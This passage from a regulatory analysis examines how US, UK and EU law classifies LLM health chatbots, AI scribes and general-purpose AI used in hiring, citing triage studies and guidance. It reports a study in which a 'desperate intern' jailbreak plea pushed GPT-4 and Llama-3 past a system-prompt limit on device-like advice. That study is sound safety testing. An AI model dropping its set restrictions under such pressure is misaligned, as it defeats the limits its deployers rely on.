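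ChatGPT in its original form fits the MHRA's first description. ChatGPT Health is closer to the second, because OpenAI trains its models specifically to give better answers about health and has built a feature around medical records. OpenAI would have to argue that explaining a test result is not a medical purpose.

The MHRA has not publicly withdrawn its 2023 view of general models, but its approach to evidence has become stricter. Its 2026 guidance on mental health apps considers how people actually use a product, and its AI Airlock programme recommended that makers use example outputs to demonstrate a product's purpose. An example like the reply about diabetic ketoacidosis would make it harder to claim that a product is not intended for diagnosis.

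### How well the chatbots perform

That reply comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a study in Nature Medicine. The researchers tested the product on 9–11 January 2026, when it was running a model they logged as gpt-5-mini thinking. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as lab results and vital signs. The researchers varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient mentioned a barrier to getting care, and whether the prompt included an "anchoring" statement that might sway the assessment. This produced 960 responses.

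ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had classified each case independently before agreeing on the right answer. Half the scenarios had a single correct level, with these results:

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
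| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The study's most striking finding, that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies, rests on only two scenarios. The chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers separately tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough in about 17% of responses.

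The result is therefore better evidence of a particular weakness than of a general failure rate. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but did badly when the danger came from how the illness was likely to develop. In the asthma case, it repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign, although the test results pointed to impending respiratory failure.

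Among patients with mild complaints who could safely have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health advised 95% to see a doctor when it lacked objective data and 34% when it had them. In the scenarios with two acceptable answers, the anchoring statement raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but with so few errors, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

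The researchers also checked whether a crisis message appeared when the patient had suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the patient had identified a method. The message appeared all 16 times when the prompt described only symptoms and history, but never when it also included lab values and vital signs, which have little bearing on suicide risk.

The test format put ChatGPT Health at a disadvantage. The prompts told it to rely only on the message it was given and to choose a level even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. It therefore could not use connected records, which are the main reason the product exists.

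OpenAI has replaced the model since then. In July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. Every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of challenging health tasks. Alexander said the latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. Such figures depend heavily on which cases are tested. For example, the January model would have scored 100% on a test made up of strokes, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic tears.

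In ordinary use, a person also has to describe the problem and act on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a trial, led by researchers at the University of Oxford, that gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out details that people leave out. Still, the gap is a reason not to judge a consumer product only by tests in which a clinician writes the prompt.

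In a larger experiment, reported in *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered a chatbot to some patients at a Chinese public hospital before their appointments. The study covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Although only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, the offer reduced the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. These changes matched the chatbot's advice, which attached cautions to 87.6% of mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers found no evidence of worse health in the short term, though patients with access were less satisfied with their visits. The experiment weakens the argument that a chatbot only provides information, because the chatbot's answers changed what doctors did.

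Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. In its published guidelines at the time, OpenAI told its models to give information without definitive medical advice and to include disclaimers directing users to professionals. But *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) compared successive generations of models and found that the share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A user may thus see a disclaimer on the product's launch page or in its terms, but not in the answer that gives the medical advice.

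### People who cannot easily see a doctor

The strongest argument for leaving these products alone is that many people have no good alternative. Alexander said that not everyone has timely access to good care, and that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes. Some clinical safety researchers partly agree. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, which they wrote, calls patient access in the United States "abysmal" and says people could soon get better health advice at little or no cost, but also warns of serious gaps in safety.

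The evidence for this benefit is still thin. In the Chinese hospital, younger, male and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot, and everyone in the experiment already had an appointment. Chen and colleagues warned that unequal access to AI tools could lead directly to unequal benefits. The Nature Medicine test is slightly more encouraging because ChatGPT Health did not give significantly less urgent advice to patients who mentioned a barrier to care.

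Martin and Peile think poorer users face more of the risk. In their view, people who are unfamiliar with chatbots or socioeconomically disadvantaged are more likely to describe their symptoms in ways that lead to errors, and they have a financial reason to believe an answer that saves them a visit. Reassurance is also more dangerous for them. If patients follow the advice ChatGPT Health gave in most of the asthma cases, those with a regular doctor will at least see someone within two days, but those without one may see nobody until the attack gets worse.

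## Decision support, note-taking and coaching tools used by clinics

A clinic that gives its doctors a general-purpose chatbot can instruct it to stay within the legal limits for unregulated software. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether such an instruction works. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that each was a decision support tool in an outpatient doctor's office, and that FDA had not authorised it because it did not count as a device. To keep that status, the model could only give information to support a health professional's judgement, not to replace or direct it. They also told the models that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

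The researchers then made three requests in each of five medical settings. They asked for preventive care advice for a hypothetical patient, then for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally pleaded as a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each set of requests five times and repeated the test with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from FDA guidance on which software counts as a device.

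| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The percentages are the share of final answers that were device-like, meaning they gave the kind of specific output the FDA regulates. In four of the preventive care runs, Llama-3 began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal.

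The intern's plea was a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to drop its restrictions. GPT-4 broke the rules in every emergency even without the plea. FDA's examples made no overall difference in the emergencies, but after the plea, Llama-3 broke the rules more often with the examples than without them.

These rates include some harmless advice. FDA's criteria make no exception for first aid, so advice to start CPR or give naloxone for an overdose counted as device-like, as did advice to give intravenous antibiotics. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to accept for Llama-3 because their examples of its advice include aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose, and aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

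Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely. But emergencies are hard for any model, because following the prompt means withholding an answer from a doctor whose patient may be dying. A company that relies on a written limit would have to test whether its software stays within it, and probably block some outputs by other means.

The study measured what the models produced, whether or not anyone intended it. American law on decision support depends on the maker's intent, so the study does not show that either model was legally a device.

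### The four American conditions

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, another product of the 2016 Cures Act, takes some of it out of the device definition. According to FDA, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. **Inputs.** The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
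2. **Information.** The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results, clinical guidelines or published studies.
3. **Recommendations.** The maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Review.** The maker intends the professional to be able to check the basis for each recommendation, and so not to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

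The condition on inputs distinguishes a single result from a series of results. A blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. FDA also treats five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, even when the software takes them from a patient's record. The agency acknowledges a continuum between one reading and many.

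The condition on recommendations rules out software for patients, such as ChatGPT Health. FDA also interprets "recommendations" narrowly, so a ranked or unranked list of possible diagnoses or treatments qualifies, but a specific diagnosis or directive doesn't.

FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and validated the algorithm, and how the software applied its logic to the patient. The software should also alert the clinician when data are missing. FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Time pressure makes this worse, so FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the condition.

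### What FDA changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that produced only one recommendation failed the condition on recommendations. FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other requirements. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) pointed out that FDA had kept an interpretation of the statute that many people think goes further than Congress intended. FDA also left "clinically appropriate" undefined. It can withdraw this policy, as it can the wellness policy that WHOOP now relies on.

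FDA paired its examples with similar functions that it would still regulate:

| Enforcement discretion | Still regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
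| Drafts a report with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* said that some of the new examples could affect the growing use of language models to summarise records. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* called FDA's approach to treatment plans a potentially significant shift, because the agency firmly ruled out recommending them in 2022 but will now consider it if a physician reviews the plan.

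FDA also stopped treating urgency as a reason for software to fail the condition on recommendations. The National Law Review called this ironic, because a year earlier the agency had rejected a petition and defended some of the positions it was now relaxing. The change probably matters little in practice, because software for urgent decisions still fails the review condition. Software intended for the emergencies in Weissman's test would therefore still be a device.

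### OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions using medical journals and other clinical sources. Stenlund (2026) reports in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* that two-thirds of American doctors use it, and that doubts are growing about its reliability for treatment decisions. Since March 2026, clinicians at the University of Texas Medical Branch have been able to question it from within their patient records system (UTMB, 2026). In December the company offered to connect it to any American hospital's records system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

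In its app store listing, OpenEvidence calls its product "Clinical Decision Support for Healthcare Professionals" and promises answers "at the point of care". It requires users to have a US health care provider identification number. But in its May 2025 terms of use, the company offered the service for "educational and informational purposes only", said it was "in no way intended to serve as a diagnostic service", and denied any intention to recommend a particular therapy (OpenEvidence, 2025).

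These descriptions support different legal arguments. If the product is purely educational, it has no medical purpose, so it doesn't need the exclusion. If it is decision support, it does need the exclusion, and the company has to accept that the product supports recommendations about diagnosis or treatment. The second argument seems stronger because it matches how the company sells the product and what doctors use it for.

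OpenEvidence easily meets the information condition, since the statute names clinical studies and guidelines. A typed question about symptoms and a potassium result is also an acceptable input, but a question about a scan or a heart trace may not be. Connecting the chatbot to electronic health records (EHRs) makes its inputs harder to control. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) lists "contextual EHR evidence" among the features of the hospital version. A record can contain hourly oxygen readings, and FDA regards software that analyses those for signs of deterioration as a device.

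The homepage has a button labelled "Construct a Workup". A workup is the set of tests a doctor orders to find out what is wrong. This fits the condition on recommendations, because FDA accepts software that analyses a patient's symptoms and gives a clinician a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. If the chatbot names a single diagnosis, the company would have to rely on enforcement discretion and show that no other answer was clinically appropriate.

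The review condition is the hardest to meet. OpenEvidence cites sources for every answer, and in July it added a feature that grades the strength of the cited evidence (OpenEvidence, 2026). This partly meets FDA's recommendations, but the citations don't show how the model weighed the studies for a particular patient. In one of FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments is a device partly because it does not identify which studies most closely match the patient.

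A doctor can also type a question about a cardiac arrest into the same box as one about long-term cholesterol treatment. OpenEvidence could say it does not intend emergency use, but Weissman's results suggest the model might answer anyway. OpenEvidence therefore has a good case for being unregulated when it answers ordinary questions from the literature, and a weaker one when it gives urgent or patient-specific directives. FDA's conditions apply to each software function separately, and it is unclear how to divide an open text box into functions.

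### Prescribing software in the European Union

European law has no equivalent set of conditions for decision support. The leading case is *Snitem and Philips France v. Premier ministre* (C-329/16), which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2017. Philips sold hospital software that helped doctors prescribe medicines in intensive care and anaesthesia. France required makers of prescribing software to obtain a national certificate. Philips and Snitem, a trade association, argued that France could not impose a further requirement on a product that already carried the EU's conformity marking as a medical device. Here Philips wanted its software to count as a device, because that status gave it access to the whole EU market.

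The court agreed that the software was a device if it used an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even though it had no direct effect on the body. The court distinguished this function from storing or transmitting data, so one program can contain both regulated and unregulated modules. The manufacturer must still intend a medical purpose, as in the earlier case about BioSemi's research equipment.

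FDA's list of software that can qualify for the American exclusion includes a function that checks a patient's information for drug interactions and allergies, so the same alert can be a device in France and unregulated in the United States. A European competitor to OpenEvidence could probably search the literature without becoming a device, but one that matched a patient's record to suitable drugs would be much closer to the Philips software.

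Device status is also more demanding in Europe because of Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation. The rule puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so most decision support that counts as a device needs approval from an outside notified body before sale. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration in health.

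The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would rewrite Rule 11 and put some software in lower risk classes. That would make it cheaper to sell decision support as a medical device, though the definition of intended purpose would stay the same.

### TORTUS and Numan at the UK regulator's workshop

In February 2026 the MHRA, the UK regulator, invited companies, clinicians, patient representatives and others to discuss how to define the intended purpose of products built on language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views and is not an MHRA policy position.

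One of the two products the delegates discussed was TORTUS, an AI scribe that transcribes a consultation, picks out the clinically relevant information and drafts notes and letters. Its maker had declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class, without outside review. It would probably move to a higher class if it began suggesting diagnoses or supporting clinical decisions. The delegates also thought that connecting it more deeply to patient records would make its errors more serious. They worried that clinicians who came to trust its accuracy would stop checking the notes, even though its safety depends on those checks.

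The other product was Nu, a health coach that the digital health care provider Numan presented as a wellness tool. Numan planned to add personalised explanations of blood test results, which ChatGPT already offers American users. The delegates thought Nu would approach the legal boundary once it used or interpreted a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it did.

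Delegates identified wording that tends to imply a medical purpose:

- verbs such as "alleviate", "analyse", "assess", "diagnose", "estimate", "evaluate", "prescribe", "reduce" and "screen";
- words for a condition, such as "abnormality", "disease", "disorder" and "syndrome";
- outputs about changes in dose or treatment, or about the risk of a particular condition.

They accepted that no single word determines whether a use is medical. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually about lifestyle, but they thought it could be medical for a patient taking obesity medication. They also warned against product names such as "Clinical Companion" for tools with no clinical purpose.

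They also considered the chatbot's wording, and regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice but not "You may have this disease". This distinction is weak because a developer can train a chatbot to add "may" to every answer, and a worried user may react to both sentences in the same way. It also fits poorly with existing MHRA guidance, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson.

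The delegates argued more convincingly that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is insufficient, because a language model does not always produce what its maker intended. Users may not know which uses the maker has validated, so they can't tell when the product has gone beyond them. The delegates wanted a product's regulatory status to depend on its actual function and risks. They also wanted technical limits, such as restricting answers to defined uses or disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools.

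They recognised that such limits might drive users to general-purpose chatbots that have none, an objection that makers of therapy chatbots also raise. They argued that unregulated language models should therefore stop giving medical advice altogether. That would remove the incentive to switch, but it would also deny advice to the many people who already ask these chatbots about their health.

A milder suggestion was that the maker of a product close to the boundary should publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how the maker prevents it from gaining new functions. Outsiders could check the statement, but the MHRA could not enforce it against a product that is not a device.

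### British guidance on AI scribes

The MHRA's formal guidance on scribes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026), applies to Great Britain and relies more on the maker's claims than the workshop delegates wanted. A scribe that transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. It still isn't one if it organises the information into lists, drafts a discharge letter, or suggests billing and record codes for conditions that someone explicitly mentioned. If TORTUS does only what the workshop document describes, it might not even need its Class I status.

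A scribe is a medical device if its maker intends it to add its own medical conclusions, such as a suggested diagnosis or treatment. An agent that decides which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval is also a medical device. If a product allows "direct diagnosis", which includes supporting a clinician in diagnostic tasks, it falls into Class IIa and needs outside certification. Otherwise it can usually stay in Class I.

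Britain appears stricter than the United States about suggested diagnoses. FDA would not enforce device rules against software that drafts a radiology report with a specific diagnosis, provided the radiologist can review the basis for the diagnosis. In one of its examples, the MHRA treats as a device a product that drafts a report from a clinician's dictation and test results and suggests diagnoses for the clinician to review. But that product shows little or none of its reasoning, which would also be a problem under FDA's condition.

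A maker's claims alone can also make a scribe a medical device. The MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions, both of which summarise a consultation. One maker presents its scribe as help with paperwork, so it is not a device, while the other scribe is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer when a product's maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. In one example, the maker says its scribe only summarises conversations, but the sales material promotes an "insights" feature that can suggest diagnoses and treatments. The MHRA treats the product as a medical device despite an on-screen warning.

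Misuse and unintended outputs of a language model do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, but the MHRA expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse before they resort to warnings. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* questioned how this could bind the maker of a scribe that is not a medical device, since the MHRA has no jurisdiction over it. The law firm suggested that the agency might treat a failure to limit the product as an implied medical claim. That would bring British law closer to American law, where a product's design can be evidence of intent.

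The guidance settled a disagreement within the British system. According to Bristows, NHS England, which runs England's health service, had in effect treated all AI scribes as medical devices, which delayed their adoption. It withdrew that interpretation when the MHRA published its own, and informed hospital leaders the same day in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The EU still has no definitive guidance on scribes.

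The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that regulators could treat similar scribes differently because of their marketing rather than how they work in practice. The MHRA's two identical scribes show that this can happen. The objection is strongest for errors in a summary, because a scribe that leaves out an allergy can harm a patient whether its maker advertises better paperwork or better diagnosis.

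Health services can still set their own conditions as buyers. Bristows noted that a scribe with inadequate limits might breach DCB0129, the clinical risk standard for NHS suppliers, and that its maker could then lose the right to sell it to NHS organisations.

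## General-purpose AI and the high-risk list in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends the intended-purpose test beyond medicine to AI in hiring, education, lending, policing and other fields. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider gives it. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation, such as an employer or a bank, that uses the system in its work.

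The test is easy to apply to a program built to sort CVs. A general-purpose chatbot can sort CVs too, but its provider may never mention recruitment, or may forbid using the chatbot for it.

### Two ways to become high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Medical device law is on that list, so a chatbot that avoids device status through its stated purpose also avoids high-risk status under this rule.

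In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever purpose the provider states. For example, a provider could not avoid the rule by calling a lift's door control a convenience feature if a fault in it could crush somebody.

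The other way to become high-risk is through Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example from employment.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose much as the Medical Device Regulation does, through the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements. It also includes the technical documentation, which may describe a use that the advertising omits.

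In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls on the Annex III list. A provider cannot take a system off the list by adding a human reviewer, and it must classify the system before sale. The draft gives the example of software that assesses the creditworthiness of companies. Annex III covers creditworthiness assessments only for natural persons, so the software is not high-risk as long as its provider does not intend it to evaluate people's personal finances.

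A system with a listed purpose can still avoid high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a person's assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. The Commission also wants authorities to assess linked systems as a whole, so that a provider cannot divide a hiring tool into modules that each look harmless.

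### Foreseeable misuse comes later

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as the medical device standard does, but also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate and manage the risks of both intended use and such misuse.

As with medical devices, that duty applies only after classification. The maker of a CV-ranking program must plan for a recruiter who rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading their applications. The provider of a chatbot that is not high-risk has no such duty, even if recruiters predictably use it in the same way.

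The Omnibus departed from this order for two new bans, in force since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it intends that output, or if the system's design or capabilities make the output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. Lawmakers thus made foreseeability a trigger for these narrow and severe harms, but did not extend it to Annex III.

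### The Council's exclusion clause of 2022

In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that each system had a purpose its provider could state in advance, and it included no separate rules for general-purpose AI. The proposal's article on changes along the supply chain treated a customer who changed the purpose of an already high-risk system as its provider, but did not expressly cover a customer who turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

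The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 4b of that text came close to a function-based rule. It applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that *may be used* as high-risk systems or as parts of them, once the Commission had adapted the requirements to general-purpose systems.

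Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information, so a company could apparently avoid the requirements by adding a paragraph to its documentation.

The clause was stricter than that summary suggests. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it was not justified if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures to stop it. The provider of a popular chatbot would almost always have reason to expect some misuse, so a strict regulator could have rejected most of the exclusions that a lenient one might have accepted at face value.

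The European Parliament wanted duties for the underlying models regardless of their use, and the final Act of 2024 largely took that approach. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the chapter on general-purpose AI models among Parliament and the Council's changes to the 2021 proposal. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI *model*, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, from a general-purpose AI *system* built on it, such as ChatGPT.

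The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a model if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker sells it. The maker must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build systems on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that follow from the models' capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

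None of these duties requires the maker to find out whether its model ranks job applicants fairly. The Act relies on the high-risk rules for systems to cover that, which apply according to a system's intended purpose. Those rules no longer contain the Council's exclusion clause, but Article 25 still has a similar exemption.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on sale, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards. It also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

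According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a deployer who uses a general-purpose system in a high-risk area has probably changed its intended purpose and so become the provider. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes the study.

The Act leaves this uncertain, because it also defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, and Article 25 does not explain when misuse becomes a change of purpose. If one recruiter pastes in one CV, it seems odd to say that the employer has created a new AI system. It is more natural to say so when a firm writes a standard prompt, tells its staff to run every application through it and relies on the results. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when the change occurs.

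Once a customer has become the provider, Article 25(2) ends the original provider's status as provider of that specific system. The original provider must still cooperate closely with the new one. The Omnibus, whose text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), spells out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
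- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Under the last sentence of Article 25(2), the original provider does not have to give this help if it "has clearly specified" that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 version mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation, but the amended version also expressly releases the provider from cooperating. Unlike the Council's 2022 clause, the exemption has no good-faith condition and does not require the provider to act when it learns of misuse.

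Article 25(4) complicates the exemption because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model or other component used in it. The agreement must cover the information and access needed for compliance, and the paragraph has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. An employer could therefore argue that a chatbot company owes it an agreement under paragraph 4 even though paragraph 2 exempts the company. The company would reply that this makes the exemption pointless, because paragraph 4 would impose the same duty that paragraph 2 removes. The company's reading seems better, but no court has considered it. The question matters more since the Omnibus added breaches of both paragraphs to those that can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large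 company.

### What the draft guidelines say about disclaimers

Article 25(1) can shift responsibility for a changed purpose only if the chatbot was not already high-risk. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider's materials present it as broadly applicable across contexts and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies in particular when high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

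A provider cannot avoid this result merely by adding a sentence to its terms of service if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" provides for or promotes the excluded uses. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) interprets this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk. The law firm points out that many providers mention human resources, recruitment or public sector decisions in their marketing and may be unable to rely on a carve-out in their terms.

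Like the Council's 2022 text, paragraph 12 covers a general-purpose system by default but lets its provider remove it by excluding high-risk uses. The draft is stricter about consistency, since the provider has to check its advertisements as well as its instructions. It is more lenient about behaviour, because the exclusion depends on the provider's materials and not on whether customers obey it. A chatbot company whose records show thousands of employers using its product to rank applicants could apparently stay outside the high-risk rules if its marketing never encouraged that use.

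It is doubtful whether the Commission's paragraph fits the Act. Article 3(12) requires a use that the provider has specified, and a provider who has merely failed to exclude hiring has not specified it. The paragraph also refers to foreseeable uses, which brings into classification an idea that the Act otherwise reserves for risk management. In the Commission's favour, a company that advertises a tool for every task at work has made a claim that covers hiring. That argument is weak for a chatbot with modest marketing and no list of exclusions.

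The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm receives 400 applications for a job. Its recruiters paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank the candidates. They then interview the top twenty. The chatbot's terms forbid using it to make or support hiring decisions.

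Annex III clearly covers this use, since it lists systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* confirms that the draft guidelines treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. The firm could not rely on Article 6(3), because ranking people by their suitability for a job involves profiling them. Having recruiters choose from the top twenty would not help either, because the ranking has already removed the other 380. The firm might have avoided the high-risk rules if it had used the chatbot only to find duplicate applications or arrange interviews.

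Who has to comply depends on how the chatbot company describes its product. The last two rows of this table follow the draft guidelines.

| The chatbot company's materials | Provider of the high-risk system | What the chatbot company owes | What the employer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude hiring clearly and consistently | The employer, if its use changes the intended purpose | No cooperation under Article 25(2) | Duties of both provider and deployer |
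| Forbid hiring in the terms but promote it in advertising | The chatbot company | Full provider duties | Deployer duties |
| Present the chatbot as useful for anything, with no exclusions | The chatbot company | Full provider duties | Deployer duties |

The model's maker has the same general duties in every row. It must document the model and inform companies that build systems on it, whether or not anyone uses the model in hiring. If the chatbot company did not make the model, it may know little about it. Schnurr notes that the provider of a system like Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model, may lack full access to information about the model. The model's maker could also owe the provider of the high-risk system a written agreement under Article 25(4). An open-source licence would not exempt the maker of a general-purpose model from that duty.

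In the first row, the chatbot company has no high-risk duties. It can suspend the employer's account for breaking its terms, but Article 25 does not require it to look for violations. In the other rows, it must manage risks, prepare technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, test its accuracy and complete a conformity assessment for recruitment. It would also have to do this for every other Annex III use that its materials cover, so it has a strong reason to exclude those uses in writing and keep to the exclusions.

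The employer has deployer duties in all three rows. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. It must also follow the instructions for use. In the second row, it cannot do this if the instructions ban use for hiring, as the terms do. A public employer would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission has drafted a template for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

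If the employer is also the provider, it has the same duties under the Act as a software manufacturer. It needs a risk management system, a quality management system and technical documentation, and it must show that the system's data meet the Act's standards. Recruitment systems do not need outside certification, so the employer would carry out the conformity assessment itself, declare that the system complies and register it in an EU database. A firm that only wanted to get through 400 CVs faster is unlikely to manage this, and may be unable to without the chatbot company's help.

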